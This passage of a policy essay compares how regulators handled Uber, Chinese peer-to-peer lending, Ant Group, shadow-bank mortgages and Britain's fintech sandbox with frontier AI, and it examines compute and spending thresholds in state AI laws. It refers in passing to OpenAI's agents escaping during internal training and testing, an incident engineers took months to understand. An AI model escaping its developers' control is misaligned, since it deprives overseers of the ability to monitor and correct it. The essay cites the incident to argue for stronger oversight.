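
Uber took the same investors' money to places with stronger laws, or with courts more willing to apply them, and often lost.

Lyft planned to start in New York in July 2014 with drivers who had no city licence. The state's attorney general went to court, complaining that Lyft had "simply waltzed into New York", as Barry and Pollman record. Lyft opened two weeks later with licensed drivers.

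Germany's taxi companies sued Uber rather than wait for a regulator to act, and in March 2015 a Frankfurt court banned UberPop, Uber's service with unlicensed drivers, throughout the country. Kang names this as a limit of the strategy, because Uber's popularity doesn't deter a competitor with the right to sue.

In Barcelona, UberPop lasted less than a year before a Spanish judge stopped it. In a case brought by the city's taxi drivers, the EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that Uber provided a transport service, so national governments could license it as one. Uber returned with licensed drivers in 2018 but left the next year, when the Catalan government required customers to book at least 15 minutes ahead.

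Denmark's courts convicted Uber drivers of running illegal taxis, and a new law required meters and seat sensors. Uber left in April 2017, about two and a half years after it arrived, and returned in 2025 by working with a licensed taxi company.

In London, Uber had a licence from the start, under a law that predated it. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, refused to renew that licence in September 2017. Its reasons included how Uber reported serious crimes and Uber's use of software that could hide its cars from officials. More than 850,000 people signed a petition supporting Uber, but the authority didn't back down. Uber could keep operating while it appealed, and it changed how it ran the business. In June 2018 a court gave it a licence for only 15 months. The authority refused again in 2019, after finding at least 14,000 trips with unauthorised drivers. A court again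 restored the licence after Uber made further changes.

These places also differed from American cities in their taxis, public transport and politics, which may explain some of the difference in outcomes. Early enforcement may also have worked partly because Uber had not yet won many users there. Still, Uber had much the same financial backing everywhere. The company did best where officials had to answer to its users, and worst where a court or licensing body could apply existing law without needing those users' support.

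### The case for breaking the rules

Kang partly defends the companies. Cities set many of their taxi limits in the 1930s, when there were too many cabs, but the limits later protected taxi owners from competition. A permit to run one New York taxi cost more than $1 million in 2013 and less than $200,000 by 2016, after ride-hailing arrived. Much of the earlier price came from the value of keeping competitors out. Barry and Pollman add that New York's taxi fleet grew from about 12,000 to 13,000 in 75 years, while Uber added nearly 12,000 cars in four years.

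Kang argues that if the companies had asked permission first, regulators might have refused before the public had a chance to try the service. By starting anyway, the companies let people judge from experience, and officials had to take those opinions into account. The public didn't always side with the company. Electric scooter firms copied Uber's tactics and reached $1 billion valuations about as quickly as any start-up ever had, but many residents disliked having scooters all over the pavement, and cities impounded them. Airbnb lost support as people blamed it for rising rents, and New York now strictly enforces its limits on short-term rentals.

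This is a good defence of breaking bad rules. Even Wansley and Weinstein accept that Uber may have done some good by ending the permit system. But the companies fought useful rules as well as protectionist ones. Barry and Pollman mention Uber's efforts to weaken insurance requirements and background checks, on which the regulators may well have been right.

They also explain when popularity is a poor guide to good law. Suppose a town relaxes its limits on water pollution to help a local factory. Residents may welcome the change because most of the dirty water flows to other towns. Users can also support a product because they don't understand what they are giving up.

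### How far the comparison reaches AI

AI developers can also gain users before legislators act. They could then ask those users to oppose a law, in addition to spending money on elections, as the industry already does. An AI system that people use every day at work would probably be even harder to take away than a cheap ride home.

Uber and AI developers use their capital quite differently, though. Barry and Pollman cite press reports from 2015 that Uber had lost $470 million on revenue of $410 million, or about $1.15 per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about three cents per dollar. Uber's investors mostly paid to attract passengers, while much of the money in frontier AI pays for chips and research. More capital let Uber expand a service that regulators could already observe, whereas it can help an AI developer build a capability they have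 never seen.

Ride-hailing was also easy for regulators to observe. An inspector could order a car through the app and find out who was driving. By contrast, the riskiest uses of a new AI model may happen inside the developer before anyone outside has access, and even OpenAI's engineers took two months to understand what its agents had done.

Officials could enforce existing taxi laws against ride-hailing companies from the first day, though many chose not to. No comparable law covered frontier models when the present AI boom began, so regulators have had to acquire their powers while the industry grew. But a large valuation offers little protection once a government has the authority to act. In June 2026, the US government got Anthropic's newest models taken offline within days, although investors then valued the company at more than ten times what Uber was worth when it listed.

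Cities could also correct mistakes in their ride-hailing rules, although some of the harm was permanent, including the bankruptcies of taxi owners and the suicides of more than a dozen taxi drivers. When Uber left Austin and Denmark, people found other ways to travel. By contrast, no one can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Kang's argument for letting the public try a product first is weaker for AI. Passengers can tell whether a ride was cheap, clean and on time, and neighbours can see a scooter blocking the pavement. But someone who uses an AI model to write software learns almost nothing about whether it would help a stranger build a weapon, and the people that weapon would harm may never have used the model.

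## Fintech: when regulators caught up, and with what tools

The risks of a loan are much harder to see than those of a taxi ride. Someone who lends money through a website may not learn for months whether the borrower can repay, or even exists. Regulators of financial technology (fintech) have therefore faced a problem more like that of AI evaluators than that of taxi inspectors. They also had stronger tools, though they often took years to use them.

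### Chinese peer-to-peer lending

A peer-to-peer (P2P) platform is a website that matches individual lenders with people or small firms that want to borrow. In the original design, the platform earns a fee, and the lenders bear the loss if a borrower defaults. China's first platforms opened in 2006 and 2007. The table uses industry figures from *PS14 Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending* (Ding, Kavuri and Milne, 2021).

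| Year | Platforms | Lenders | Loans made in the year | Platforms failed or in trouble, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 50 | no figure | $0.5bn | no figure |
| 2013 | 800 | 250,000 | $15.9bn | no figure |
| 2014 | 1,575 | 1.16m | $37.9bn | 395 |
| 2015 | 2,595 | 5.86m | $147.3bn | 1,686 |
| 2016 | 2,448 | 13.75m | $309.6bn | 3,407 |

Savers and small firms had good reasons to use the platforms. Banks paid savers about 3.3%, partly because the government capped deposit rates, while most platforms offered between 12% and 24%. State-owned banks preferred to lend to state enterprises and large companies, so small firms had few other places to borrow.

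As competition grew after 2012, platforms began promising to repay lenders even if borrowers defaulted. By 2016 almost all of them did, according to *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?* (Huang, 2022). The promise turned a matching service into something like a bank, but without a bank's capital. In mid-2014 the average platform had registered capital of 23.7 million yuan, or $3.8 million. If such a platform guaranteed 1 billion yuan of loans, defaults on 2.4% of the money would wipe out its capital. It could then keep its promises only by finding a rescuer or paying old lenders with new lenders' money, which is a Ponzi scheme.

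Ezubao, one of the best-known platforms, was a Ponzi scheme. It opened in July 2014 and promised returns of 9% to 14.6%, Fortune (2016) reported. About 95% of the projects it advertised were fake. By the time it failed in December 2015, it had collected 59.8 billion yuan from more than 900,000 people, and it never repaid 38 billion of that, according to Asia Times. Its chairman received a life sentence. Ezubao's customers protested outside government offices to get their money back, whereas Uber's had pressed officials to leave the company alone.

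China's banking regulator published draft rules for peer-to-peer lending on 28 December 2015, according to the law firm Gide's *China Releases Draft P2P Lending Rules for Public Comment* (2016). The final version took effect in August 2016. It banned platforms from taking deposits or guaranteeing loans, and capped each person's borrowing at 200,000 yuan from one platform and 1 million yuan across all platforms. Platforms also had to register with local regulators.

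### How far behind the regulators were

More than a million people had lent through the platforms by the end of 2014, so that is a reasonable date for when they came into wide use. It is harder to say when regulators had responded adequately.

| Possible adequate response | Date | Lag after the end of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| General guidelines on internet finance | July 2015 | about 7 months |
| Binding rules for P2P platforms | August 2016 | about 20 months |
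| No platforms left | November 2020 | about 70 months |

The July 2015 guidelines are a weak candidate for when regulators caught up, because they contained only high-level principles, as the law firm Han Kun (2022) points out. The August 2016 rules were detailed and binding, but most of the failures that hurt lenders came later. Ding and colleagues count 454,000 lenders caught in failed platforms by the end of 2016 and 2.15 million by the end of 2018. That count evidently leaves out Ezubao, but even with its victims added, more people were caught in 2017 and 2018 than in all earlier years. The lag was therefore at least 20 months, and arguably almost six years.

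The rules probably caused some of the later failures. For *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?*, Chen and colleagues interviewed executives, lawyers and officials, who said the registration requirements kept changing and that platforms could not meet them in practice. In Shenzhen, a platform needed approval from seven government departments and an account at a bank with a local subsidiary. That excluded small banks, and the big ones either weren't interested or charged about ten times as much. The government postponed the registration deadline from June to December 2018 and then changed the scheme again. Lenders panicked and withdrew their money, which brought down more platforms.

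*The Fall of Online P2P Lending in China* goes further and blames the end of the industry on failures by central and local regulators rather than on the business itself. That seems too generous to the industry, because owners ran off with the money in 1,219 of the 6,292 collapses that Huang counts. But closing every platform is a poor measure of success, since P2P lending survived in the United States and Britain.

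Most of the original delay was deliberate. Ding and colleagues think the government left the industry alone after 2012 because it wanted more credit for small firms. Officials also thought that P2P lending was too small to be dangerous and that they could close it down if necessary. The regulator finished the rules less than eight months after publishing a draft.

Capital intensity doesn't explain the delay either. Platforms were so cheap to start that regulators had thousands to watch. At the average of $3.8 million each, the 1,575 platforms in 2014 would have had about $6 billion of registered capital in total, less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in a single round in May 2026. Huang argues that the crowded market encouraged risky guarantees and made fraud harder to catch. He recommends raising the barriers to entry if a regulator can't quickly expand its capacity. Abundant capital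 did contribute through the millions of savers who supplied the money that the platforms lent.

The United States raised such a barrier much sooner, using securities laws from the 1930s. In November 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission decided that these laws covered the claims on loans that platforms sold to lenders, and it ordered Prosper, a platform that had opened in 2006, to stop selling them unregistered. Registration was expensive, and only Prosper and one rival, LendingClub, survived it. American lenders got better information, but small investors lost most of their choice of platforms.

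### Ant Group and the 30% rule

Ant Group, which grew out of the online retailer Alibaba, runs Alipay, China's biggest payment app. Regulators had only one company to watch, but it was enormous. Caixin's *What You Need to Know About Ant Group's Suspended IPO* (2021) reports that in June 2020 customers owed 2.15 trillion yuan (about $332 billion) on loans made through Ant's platform. About 1.7 trillion yuan of that was consumer credit, or 21% of all short-term consumer loans in China, according to Retail Banker International.

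Ant itself had funded only 2% of the credit. The rest came from banks and other partners, and from investors who bought securities backed by the loans. Ant found the customers, assessed their credit and earned fees, so it could keep growing without much capital of its own.

In autumn 2020 Ant was about to sell roughly $35 billion of shares, the largest offering ever. The sale would have valued it at more than $300 billion, above the value of China's biggest bank, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2020). On 2 November regulators summoned Ant's co-founder, Jack Ma, and published draft rules for online lenders. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start.

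The draft required an online lender to fund at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank. It also limited borrowing, and required firms that lent across regions to have at least 5 billion yuan in capital, as IFR's *Shanghai Stock Exchange suspends Ant Group's A-share IPO* reports. In February 2021 the banking regulator made the 30% share binding through its rules for commercial banks.

To see how this ties growth to a firm's own capital, let K be a lender's capital, b the amount it may borrow for each yuan of capital, and s the share of each joint loan it must fund. The most it can lend together with its partners is

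L = K(1 + b)/s.

A lender that has 10 billion yuan of capital and may borrow four times that amount can fund 50 billion yuan of loans. The table shows how much joint lending this supports and how much each party would lose if borrowers failed to repay 5% of the money.

| Lender's share | Total joint loans | Lender's loss | Partner banks' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,500bn yuan | 2.5bn yuan | 122.5bn yuan |
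| 30% | 167bn yuan | 2.5bn yuan | 5.8bn yuan |

With a 2% share, the lender can expose its partners to about 21 times as much loss as with a 30% share, while losing the same amount itself. With a 30% share, it can double its lending only by doubling its capital, which takes time and requires investors willing to bear the risk.

Ant funded 2% of the 2.15 trillion yuan in loans, or 43 billion yuan. Funding 30% would have taken 645 billion yuan. The difference, about $90 billion, was over two and a half times the proceeds of the planned share sale. This is an upper limit, since the 30% rule covered only joint loans and Ant could have borrowed some of the money. Ant could also have moved toward introducing customers to banks for a fee, and regulators would then have had to decide whether that still counted as lending.

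### Whether the halt was political

On 24 October, nine days before the draft appeared, Ma gave a speech accusing Chinese bankers of a "pawnshop mentality". MERICS's *China's fintech giant Ant Financial reined in by politics* suggests the speech may have triggered the halt. The timing supports that view, because regulators had already approved the share sale and Ant had disclosed in its prospectus that it funded only 2% of its loans. Officials worried about this could have acted before investors placed their orders.

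Regulators were already writing new rules before the speech. The central bank published draft rules for financial conglomerates in July 2019, 15 months earlier, and finished them in September 2020, according to a timeline in the South China Morning Post. The November draft also covered more than 200 online lenders, according to BloombergQuint's *Why China Changed the Rules on Jack Ma's Ant Group*. Regulators had probably started on that draft before the speech too, since it came out only nine days afterward.

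The Shanghai Stock Exchange gave a narrower reason in its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd*, which said that the changed regulatory environment meant Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing or disclosure. That concern is reasonable, since buyers would have paid a price based on a business model that regulators were about to restrict, but it doesn't explain why the regulators acted so late.

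Politics probably explains the timing of the halt better than it explains the 30% rule. Whatever the motive, Ant's case is poor evidence that a rich company can hold off a determined government. But Ant had offered one of its main consumer loans since 2015, about five years before the government cracked down.

### Mortgages outside the banks

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to wherever the rules are lightest. American mortgages are a good place to measure it because banks and non-banks sell almost the same product under different rules. The non-banks, which economists call shadow banks, don't take deposits and so escape much of the regulation banks face. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and online lenders grew especially fast.

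*Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) tries to separate the effect of regulation from that of better technology. It uses four changes that increased the burden on traditional lenders after the financial crisis.

- Banks had to hold more capital.
- New capital rules made it more expensive for banks to own the right to collect mortgage payments.
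- Lenders faced lawsuits over earlier mortgages.
- Some lenders moved to a stricter federal supervisor after their old one closed.

These changes affected some places more than others, depending on which banks operated there. Buchak and colleagues could therefore use a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in places the rules affected strongly with changes in places they barely affected. In a hypothetical example, shadow banks start with 30% of the market in each of two counties. Their share rises to 45% in the county whose banks face tougher rules and to 36% in the other. The estimated effect of the rules is 15 minus 6, or nine percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two counties would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

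In the comparisons, banks retreated where their regulatory burden grew most, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Buchak and colleagues then built a model of the mortgage market, which they used to attribute about 60% of shadow banks' national growth to regulation and about 30% to technology. In a 2017 draft the figures were up to 55% and 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, so the exact split depends somewhat on the model, though regulation has the larger share in both versions.

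Tighter rules for banks were enough to produce this growth, even without looser rules for shadow banks, because customers could get the same mortgage from someone else. The shadow banks also needed little capital of their own, since they sold most of their loans. A lender that can sell a loan soon after making it can lend the same money again. Chicago Booth notes that the online lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee mortgages.

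In a follow-up study, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues conclude that any assessment of a rule for banks has to account for how shadow banks respond. Similarly, an AI safety rule that covered only certain types of company could shift work to companies it didn't cover, especially for applications that many firms can build. That shift would be harder at the frontier because few other companies have enough chips.

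### The British sandbox

Supervision can also attract capital. In November 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms test new financial products on a limited number of customers under close supervision. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the sandbox works.

1. A firm applies, and the FCA decides whether its product is a genuine innovation that would benefit consumers.
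2. A case officer helps the firm design the test, add safeguards for customers and apply for authorisation.
3. The firm tests the product for six months and reports regularly to the FCA.
4. It submits a final report, leaves the sandbox and can apply for permanent authorisation.

The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants to its regulatory sandbox, in five groups, between November 2016 and April 2019. Cornelli and colleagues had good enough data on 56 of these start-ups, and compared those that had just entered with those that would enter later. Because the FCA had chosen all of them, this removes some of the bias from comparing promising firms with ordinary ones. The researchers also compared 54 of the start-ups with 158 similar firms that never entered.

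In a given quarter, a firm had about a 6.1% chance of raising money. Entering the sandbox added 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about half. Firms that entered also raised about 15% more over the following two years. That figure is less reliable, because firms raised nothing in 94% of quarters, and a percentage change is hard to define when most amounts are zero. Cornelli and colleagues got similar results with methods designed for such data.

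Supervision seems to have reassured investors who knew little about a firm. Young and small firms gained most, while firms that belonged to large listed companies gained nothing. Foreign investors and first-time backers responded more strongly than domestic and existing ones. The benefit was about half as large if the chief executive had a background in financial law, presumably because they had less need for a case officer.

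Firms did not enter the sandbox at random, as Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge. A firm might have entered just when its product was ready to sell, and raised money for that reason. But the firms showed no unusual rise in funding before they entered, and most of the increase came within a year after entry. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) also finds benefits for the wider industry, so the firms in the sandbox were probably not just taking investment from others.

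A link between funding and supervision doesn't show which came first. A regulator that helps start-ups raise money may speed up an industry while learning more about it. Similarly, an outside test could help a little-known AI developer that passes it raise money, while the tester learns more about the developer. A pass is less likely to matter for Anthropic, which investors already know well.

### What the financial regulators could use

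China's P2P regulators began without most of the tools that bank supervisors normally have. Without a licensing system, they had no reliable list of firms. Ding and colleagues report 2,595 platforms for 2015, but the banking regulator counted more than 3,600 that November, according to Caixin's *Is China's Once-Booming P2P Sector Facing a Dead End?* (2019). A regulatory official later put the peak at about 5,000, according to Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020).

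Inspection would also have helped. If 95% of Ezubao's projects were fake, an inspector who checked three at random would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding all three genuine. The check required the right to ask for the borrowers' names and somebody to contact them, but no special technology. Yet an official told Chen and colleagues that even in 2015 the banking regulator knew little about what P2P firms were doing.

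| Tool | Use in finance | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Keeps unapproved firms out and gives the regulator a list of the rest | No general licence in the US or EU, though both governments can restrict some models |
| Routine reporting | Shows changes in a firm's loans, losses and customers | Reports of serious incidents in the EU and California |
| Inspection | Lets the regulator check the firm's reports against its records | European Commission evaluations; elsewhere, mostly access that developers agree to |
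| Capital rule | Limits growth and makes owners bear losses first | None |

Financial regulators can use these tools together. For example, a lender reports its loans every quarter, an inspector checks a sample, and the regulator raises the capital requirement or suspends the licence if the figures are wrong. AI regulators have some of these tools but can't yet combine them as easily. Incident reports are much less useful if nobody has the right to look for incidents that the developer didn't report.

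However, regulators can have the tools and still act late. Chinese officials already licensed and inspected banks when P2P lending began, but for years they chose not to treat the platforms as banks. They lost time deciding which rules should apply, and AI regulators could too.

### Where money cannot absorb the loss

A capital rule works because financial losses are losses of money, which capital can absorb. Suppose a lender has 100 billion yuan of loans and 10 billion yuan of its own capital. If borrowers fail to repay 6 billion, the owners lose 6 billion and everyone who lent to the company still gets paid. Regulators can use many years of default data to estimate how much capital is enough, and investors can demand a higher return for taking more risk.

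Some harms from AI fit this pattern. If an AI agent damages a company's computers, the developer can pay for the repairs, and insurers can gradually learn what such accidents cost. But if a model helps someone cause an epidemic, payment can't undo the deaths, the damage could exceed everything the developer owns, and there is no record of similar disasters from which to calculate a price. This is a serious problem for proposals to give AI developers bank-style capital buffers.

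The 30% rule, which requires a little more capital for each new loan, also relies on risk growing roughly in line with lending. Danger from an AI model doesn't grow so evenly with its use, because one person with the right skills may do great damage with a model that a million others use harmlessly.

Financial regulators can also let a bad business wind down. Chinese P2P loans outstanding fell from about 1,060 billion yuan in May 2018 to 667 billion in mid-2019 as borrowers repaid, platforms closed and lenders took losses. This ruined some families, but closed platforms could not arrange new loans. Closing an AI developer, by contrast, would not recall any open-weight models it had already released.

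## How high costs can make developers easier to oversee

Chinese regulators struggled to keep track of P2P lending partly because almost anyone could afford to start a platform. Very few companies can afford to build a frontier AI model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. With so few companies to watch, a regulator can follow their spending and start preparing before a new model is ready. High costs could therefore shorten regulators' response time even while abundant capital shortens the response window.

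### What regulators can see from outside

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect because they take up so much space and use so much power. A government can keep chips from someone, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Regulators can also count chips and the operations they perform, and a few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest features.

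A rough calculation shows how conspicuous a large training run is. The number of chips it needs is

N = C/(p·u·t),

where C is the number of operations in the run, p is the most operations a chip can perform per second, u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Several laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If it reaches 40% of that, a developer needs about 29,000 of them to finish such a run in 100 days. At two kilowatts per chip, roughly OpenAI's ratio at the end of 2023, they would draw nearly 60 megawatts.

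A developer can't hide a gigawatt data centre for long. It needs permits and a grid connection, and Epoch AI already tracks the largest data centres with satellite images and permit records. A site that size takes about two years to build, so regulators get plenty of notice that somebody will soon have more compute. But they can't tell from the construction what the compute will produce, or even who will use it. xAI built Colossus 1 for itself and then rented all of it to Anthropic. A 60-megawatt training run is also hard to spot inside a gigawatt site.

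The US government was preparing to collect this information itself when Sastry and colleagues wrote. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for data centres, which is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the threshold for models but not the one for data centres.

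Control over the supply of chips has changed just as quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration limited most countries to 50,000 advanced chips a year unless the buyers met strict security requirements. The Trump administration dropped that rule four months later.

Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, suggested a lighter measure in which companies that rent out very large amounts of compute would check who their customers are and ask how they plan to use it. They warned that heavier rules might drive developers to train on scattered or less advanced chips, which would be much harder to monitor.

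### What investors find out

Developers that need this much money also have to explain their spending to investors. Until Anthropic filed its S-1 in October 2026, outsiders could only estimate how much of its compute bill went to research and how much to serving customers. The filing showed that most of the bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development. That gives regulators a useful clue to how hard the company is pushing toward its next model.

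However, securities law exists to protect investors, so a company has to disclose a dangerous capability only if it matters to the business. The information is also several months old when it comes out. A private American developer doesn't have to publish accounts, and lenders usually keep what they learn confidential.

New York now asks for some of this information directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires a large private developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. If the developer is publicly listed, it must name only owners of 50% or more, presumably because American securities law already requires most holders above 5% to identify themselves.

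### Where the laws draw the line

Legislators can't list the dangerous models in advance, so they use cost as a stand-in for danger. They measure cost by the operations used in training, the money spent on compute, or the developer's revenue. The SB 53 figures below come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute. The SB 1047 figures come from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign rules.

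| Law | Which models | Which developers have the fullest duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed September 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and at least $100m of compute, with a lower tier for fine-tuned versions | Any developer of such a model |
| SB 53, California (in effect since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500m in the previous calendar year |
| RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500m in the previous calendar year |
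| SB 315, Illinois (signed July 2026) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500m in the previous calendar year |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or any other model the Commission designates | Any provider of such a model |

The three state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. They also add the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer or share an owner with it.

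SB 53 gives some duties to developers with revenue of $500 million or less, although CSIS describes it as covering only those with more. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report when they release it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

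Civil penalties also apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that ignores its duties risks little unless it retaliates against employees who raise the alarm, because those employees can sue. New York limits its penalties in the same way. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the first state to require annual outside audits, but these too apply only to large developers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

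The EU threshold works a little differently. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, but a provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. One practical advantage of this test, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, is that developers allocate compute before they start training, so they should know early that a model will pass the threshold. They have two weeks to tell the AI Office. A regulator would not get such early notice from a test based on revenue or on the finished model.

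### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think laws should apply to AI developers based on how much they spend on research. As an example, they suggest a rule covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Their main objection to compute thresholds is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to have covered it. If thresholds were based on dangerous capabilities instead, a developer could avoid regulation by not testing for those capabilities.

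Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage the security systems, or dozens of small models might work together on something none could do alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. The escape of OpenAI's agents supports the comparison because it happened during internal training and testing, and better monitoring might have stopped it.

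Regulating the developer also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. The developer could report at regular intervals on any new capabilities it has found in anything it is training or using, and report major decisions in between.

A developer might split its research among several companies to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank supervisors already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to a second problem, that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, though they think the leading firms would still need rules of their own.

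The 2025 accounts of the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax already show that problem. Z.ai was spending about $620 million a year and MiniMax about $420 million, so both would fall below the $1 billion trigger even if a regulator counted every dollar as research. Their revenue was also far below $500 million. Yet a Z.ai model was the leading open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks in October 2026, only six to seven months behind the best closed models.

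### Two developers the laws can miss

Two hypothetical developers illustrate the gaps. The first, a laboratory, has raised $10 billion and spends $3 billion a year on research. It trained a model using 3×10^26 operations, for about $400 million, and uses the model only for its own research. It has no customers or revenue.

The second developer is a follower with $100 million of revenue. It spends $200 million a year on research, including $120 million on compute. Its final training run took 5×10^24 operations and cost $8 million, because it distilled a larger model. The resulting model is about as capable as frontier models were six months earlier, and anyone can download it.

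| Rule | Does it cover the laboratory? | Does it cover the follower? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | No |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, basic duties | Yes | No |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, full duties | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Above the threshold, but the research exemption may apply | Only if the Commission designates the model |
| RAISE before its amendment | Yes | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1bn trigger | Yes | No |
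| Michigan's HB 4668, a bill | Yes | Probably |

The three state laws require very little of the laboratory. Because it hasn't released its model, it doesn't have to publish the short transparency report. It must report serious incidents and not mislead the public, but California and New York couldn't fine it for breaking either rule. If it starts selling in January 2027 and earns $5 billion that year, it won't count as a large developer until January 2028.

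New York created this gap when it aligned its law with California's. According to JD Supra, the original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this test with the revenue threshold. A law that covered developers who met either test would include both rich laboratories and established sellers.

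A follower that distills a frontier model is harder to cover. The original RAISE Act also treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. The follower's model would qualify, but the company would not be covered because it has not spent $100 million training frontier models. Michigan's bill comes closest to covering it, because the bill applies to any model that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer spent more than $100 million developing models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks legislators may drop this feature, as those in New York did.

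When he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. The follower is a good example of what worried him, although SB 53 does not cover it either.

### What counts as a cost

The answer for the follower also depends on which costs are counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a developer spends on a model's technical development, including work that didn't end up in the final version, but not salaries or hardware purchases. The table shows how much difference this makes to the follower's $120 million.

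| Compute used for | Cost | Final run only | Casper and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $8m | $8m | $8m |
| The larger model it distilled | $50m | – | $50m |
| Generating training data | $20m | – | $20m |
| Failed runs and discarded versions | $35m | – | $35m |
| Tests that only reduce risk | $7m | – | – |
| Total | $120m | $8m | $113m |

One Illinois bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train or cost more than $100 million in compute. The follower's model exceeds the cost limit under the fuller count but falls far below it if only the final run is counted. SB 1047 would not have covered the model under either count, because it required a model to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds. At the follower's price per operation, $113 million buys about 7×10^25 operations, which is below the American compute threshold but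 seven times the EU's.

DeepSeek's V3 model shows why developers might prefer the narrow count. DeepSeek reported that V3 cost less than $6 million to develop, but Casper and colleagues point out that this figure excluded the cost of R1, the stronger model V3 had learned from. They also criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that would count only the complete training run and exclude repeated calculations and abandoned versions.

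Their other principles deal mostly with ways to game the count.

- A developer needn't count open models or data that it gets free from others. But if it released the material itself in roughly the previous six months, regulators may want to count it. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and treat it as free.
- Work that only reduces risk is exempt, so that developers don't save money on safety to stay under the limit. They have to justify each exemption.
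- Developers may estimate what they can't measure, such as the compute behind another company's service, but must explain their estimates in an itemised report that an auditor can check.
- Cost and compute should have separate thresholds, and passing either should be enough. Paying people to write training data costs a lot but uses no compute, while generating it by machine does the opposite, so a developer could otherwise choose whichever kept it below the limit.
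- Regulators should update the thresholds regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

Toner and Fist expected such gaming because bank customers already do it. American banks have to report transactions above $10,000, so some people break large sums into smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan also list several hard questions that anyone counting compute has to answer. For example, if a large AI system designs a much more efficient model, does the compute that went into the system count toward the model's total?

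Even strict accounting can understate the capability of a model trained by copying another. Suppose the follower pays $2 million to use a rival's model as the teacher instead of spending $50 million to build its own. Its counted spending falls from $113 million to $65 million, although the finished model may be just as capable. The rival's much larger training bill does not count, because the follower never paid it.

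### How a threshold wears out

A spending threshold also becomes less useful as AI gets cheaper to build. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling costs. More developers can afford any given level of capability (the access effect), but the biggest spenders can use the same savings to build more capable systems (the performance effect). New capabilities should therefore still appear first at the richest developers, while older ones spread to developers that spend too little to be covered by the threshold.

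Suppose the first model with a dangerous capability costs K, and the cost of reaching that capability falls by a factor of d each year. It drops below a threshold H after T years, where

T = ln(K/H)/ln(d).

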